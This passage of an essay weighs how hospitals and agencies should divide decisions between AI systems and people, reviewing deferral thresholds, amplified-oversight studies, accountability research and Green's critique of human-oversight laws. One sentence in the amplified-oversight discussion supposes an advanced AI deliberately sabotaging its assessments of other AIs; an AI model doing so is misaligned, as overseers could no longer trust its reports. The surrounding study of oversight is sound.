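Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's probability, a cost of $10 for a radiologist's time and a price for each missed diagnosis. For airspace opacity, a cloudiness in the lungs that can indicate pneumonia, the AI should decide nearly everything if a miss is priced at less than about $100. As that price rises, radiologists should take more cases, up to about half, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with radiologists reading everything alone, the most accurate division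 reduced the harm from errors and saved about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient.

This is a strong argument for withholding a prediction when the AI is unsure. It conflicts with the earlier fact-checking experiment, where the best policy showed people uncertain predictions, though the benefit was negligible. The argument would also weaken if training could correct the two mistakes, because many more cases should then go to radiologists who can see the AI's output.

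The calculation assumes that radiologists would work the same way if they knew the AI was handling the easy cases. It also covers only one condition at a time, whereas the breathless patient may have three. Someone also has to choose the price of a missed diagnosis. A hospital that sets it at $90 has decided that no radiologist will look at most of these X-rays. No radiologist could justify a missed diagnosis among them, so whoever set the price has to be accountable.

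A hospital can't avoid this choice by adopting a general rule such as "follow whoever is more confident". *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers fixed rules that turn several judges' probabilities into a single yes or no. It proves that any such rule will sometimes do worse than the least accurate judge, unless it always follows the same judge except when another is completely certain. A hospital can still assign cases well, but it needs data on how its own doctors and software make mistakes.

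### Amplified oversight

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected this kind of data for a different task, checking whether sentences written by an AI are true. Their general aim, which they call "amplified oversight", is to use AI to help people supervise AI, even when the AI is better than they are at the task. The 1,918 sentences came from a Gemini model's answers. An AI checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of them correctly. People recruited online judged 75.1% correctly, or 80.6% when the majority view of several people counted as the answer.

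The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. When this was 62% or lower, people decided instead. They decided 280 sentences, about one in seven. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

They then tested what to show people judging these difficult sentences. Different groups saw search results, quotations from web pages, the AI's reasoning, its verdict, its confidence, or some combination. Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3% for individual raters. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

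Showing the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict together helped people more when the AI was right and hurt them more when it was wrong. People were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out because the AI was often wrong on these sentences.

This result supports showing people evidence without a recommendation more strongly than most of the earlier experiments do, because people saw the evidence only when the AI was unsure. With several raters per sentence and the evidence on screen, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. But the comparison with 89.3% probably overstates the benefit of showing the evidence, because the two groups worked at different times and some of the later raters had already done the task.

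With practice, individual raters improved, judging 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help in a final round, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that the right kind of help changes as people improve. A hospital that chose its display by testing new staff could find two years later that the display was making them less accurate.

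A larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight sets of questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was safe and whether a model was lying. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The groups and Claude often erred on different questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have been right 78.0% of the time.

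No real method came close. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of confidence measures, models and human groups. Even with the best rule for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below using the better of the two sources. Giving people AI assistance didn't solve the problem either. One form of assistance listed up to three answers in random order, with a short argument for each, and didn't show which one the AI preferred. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the list, so they became less able to correct the AI, which is the main reason to involve them.

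That result seems to count against tools that set out options without recommending one, though the comparison wasn't a randomised experiment. The AI also wrote the arguments itself without searching the web, while the earlier study showed people quotations from outside sources. Together, the two studies suggest that people correct an AI better when they have something to check it against. For the doctor with the breathless patient, the X-ray and blood tests could provide that check, and would probably be more useful than three paragraphs from the model that has just deferred.

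### Judging the process or the outcome

The doctor's behaviour will also depend on what a review panel asks about. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people must justify how they decided, from outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed much of the experimental research in 1999. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) revisits this research and its weaknesses.

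In laboratory studies, process accountability usually works better than outcome accountability. When people expect to explain their reasoning, they search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and are less likely to keep investing in a failing plan. One explanation is that people judged on results become anxious without learning how to do better, while people judged on process are reassured that they won't be blamed if a careful decision has an unlucky result.

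Patil and colleagues doubt that all of this carries over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, people didn't know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so the safest course was to think about every side of the question. A hospital tells its staff which procedure is approved, so they can protect themselves by following it, even when it is defective. The experimenters may also have treated the process groups more respectfully by interviewing them about their thinking, while some outcome groups just got a bonus for correct answers.

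Both problems arise when a doctor reviews g-AMIE's drafts. A doctor judged only on outcomes should probably sign nearly every draft unchanged, since edits did more harm than good to the diagnosis. If the doctor is judged only on process, they can scroll to the end of each note and click "approve" without reading it, and the log will still show that they completed every review.

Holding people accountable for both their process and their results may work better than holding them accountable for only one. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared these approaches in forecasters. Those who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for their process, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their results.

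In a hospital, the two kinds of accountability could also apply to different people. A single missed pneumonia is weak evidence that a doctor was careless, because careful doctors miss some too, so a panel should ask that doctor about the process. Over many patients, though, luck largely averages out. Suppose an AI defers to doctors on 200 patients with pneumonia. At the rates of wrongly untreated patients in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, doctors would fail to treat about 62 of them if they did as well as without AI, and about 84 if the deferral misled them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The managers who chose the threshold could therefore fairly answer for the outcome, provided that somebody counts the untreated patients.

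### Green's case against human oversight

Many laws assume that an algorithm is safe if a person reviews its output. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions if those decisions get "meaningful human review". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on such oversight and concludes that these policies have two flaws. Most research suggests that people can't reliably do the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, while vendors and agencies shift the blame to the staff who operate them.

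Withholding a recommendation can serve the same purpose. A company can say that its product never tells anyone what to do, and a regulator may accept this as proof that a person is in control. But a person in control can still decide badly, as many clinicians did after a deferral, so the company's claim could be true without protecting anyone.

Green would replace the individual overseer with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, adding a human wouldn't make it acceptable.

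One reply is that people can sometimes oversee an AI if their task is small enough. The raters in the Google DeepMind study were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences they received. Jain and colleagues, who don't discuss Green, also give reasons to keep people involved that don't depend on accuracy. Human values change, so people will have to say what they want in new situations. An advanced AI might also deliberately sabotage its assessments of other AIs, so those assessments shouldn't be the only check. These are good reasons to have human overseers somewhere, but they don't show that a particular clerk or doctor can oversee a particular tool, so Green could accept them all and still ask for evidence of that.

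Another reply is that institutions can fail too. The bail recommendations that Kentucky's legislature approved increased releases only temporarily, and US immigration officials stopped their risk tool from recommending release. Democratic approval can make a bad algorithm look legitimate, perhaps even more convincingly than a human signature can. Green's proposal would therefore need to include repeated reviews of the tool's performance, with the power to withdraw it.

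One objection to demanding strong evidence is that it would also delay good tools. Clinicians in the hospital experiment made many mistakes without AI too, so keeping software out isn't a safe default. This objection has some force in medicine, but less where a mistaken algorithm could wrongly take away thousands of people's benefits before anyone noticed.

Finally, a person who is harmed may want someone to hear their case, even if the listener is no more accurate than the software. Approving an algorithm in advance doesn't let an institution reconsider one patient's treatment. This is a reason to have both institutional oversight of the algorithm and human oversight of individual decisions. Green's argument is most convincing against policies that require only human oversight.

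The g-AMIE study provides the sort of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. An agency could use its results to justify having doctors check for missing facts and urgent risks, but not yet to justify telling patients that a doctor's review makes the diagnosis more accurate.

### Conditions for a fair handover

When an AI withholds a recommendation, somebody else has to decide, and it is fair to hold that person responsible only if they could have decided well. Porter and colleagues tie moral responsibility to knowledge and control. For a doctor, knowledge requires information and competence, and control requires time and authority. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires a stated reason for the withholding and a record of it, because a forum can't question anyone usefully without knowing what happened. The table applies these six conditions to the patient whose pneumonia score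 is missing.

| Condition | What it requires for the breathless patient |
|---|---|
| Information | The X-ray, test results and history, and how often deferred patients turn out to have pneumonia |
| Competence | Recent practice at diagnosing pneumonia without a score |
| Time | Enough to examine the patient again, and a limit on deferrals per shift |
| Authority | Power to order tests, start antibiotics or call in a senior colleague |
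| Stated reason | A specific explanation, such as a blurred image |
| Record | What the screen showed, why the software deferred, and the doctor's reasons for the decision |

Even a qualified doctor may be less competent without a score if they normally see one, because they may get little practice at working without it. The raters in the Google DeepMind study became much better at their task with practice. The hospital could set aside some ordinary cases for doctors to diagnose before the score appears, so that their first unaided diagnosis in months isn't a hard one.

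Authority means more than being named on the screen. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's drafts were formally in charge but couldn't ask the patient a question. The doctor on the ward can, which is a large advantage. A junior doctor who needs a consultant's permission to start antibiotics has less authority than "the model defers to you" implies, so the message should go to the consultant as well.

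The software's stated reason for deferring should help the doctor decide what to do next. If the X-ray was blurred, the doctor can repeat it. If the patient is unlike those in the training data, a new X-ray won't help, and the doctor should rely on the examination and the blood tests. If the software deferred because doctors usually do better on such cases, the doctor has no reason to think this one is unusually hard. The doctor can't tell which of these applies from the message "The model defers to you."

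The software should keep the withheld score in its record even though the doctor doesn't see it. Otherwise nobody could later check whether the score would have helped or whether the threshold was sensible. The software can fill in most of the record, leaving the doctor to write a sentence or two. If each entry took a minute, forty deferrals would still take forty minutes of a shift, which is another reason to limit their number.

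Suppose the doctor gives no antibiotics and the patient does have pneumonia. In one version, it is mid-afternoon and the message says the image was blurred. The doctor repeats the X-ray, examines the patient again, finds no fever and a normal white cell count, and writes down why pneumonia seems unlikely. All six conditions hold. A review panel can fairly ask this doctor to justify the decision, and the doctor may well succeed, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

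In the other version, it is three in the morning and this is the fortieth deferral of the shift. The screen shows no reason for it, the senior doctor is in surgery, and four other patients are waiting. The doctor looks at the high score for heart failure, gives diuretics and moves on. This doctor had the X-ray and the formal power to prescribe, but not the time to use them properly. The panel should start with the hospital, which chose the staffing and accepted the threshold, and with the developer, whose message did not explain the deferral.

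The doctor would still be partly responsible. Starting antibiotics and reviewing them in the morning would have taken very little time, and having no time to rule out pneumonia was a good reason to do so. When one condition isn't met, the doctor's share of responsibility falls in proportion to how much that limited what they could do, so it doesn't excuse a choice they could easily have made differently.

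A hospital that can't meet the conditions at night could send deferred cases to an on-call radiologist, or agree in advance that doctors should treat deferred patients for pneumonia until someone has time to look again. The second policy would give some people antibiotics they don't need, which has its own harms, including drug resistance. Showing the doubtful scores instead would probably be worse, as it was in the hospital experiment.

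None of these studies tested the six conditions together, so how much each one contributes is a guess. A hospital could find out by randomly assigning wards to the plain message or to a fuller handover with a reason, a limit on deferrals and a colleague on call, and comparing how many patients with pneumonia went untreated. Time is the condition most likely to fail in practice, because it costs the most, and a hospital that bought the software to save doctors' time will be reluctant to give up those savings.
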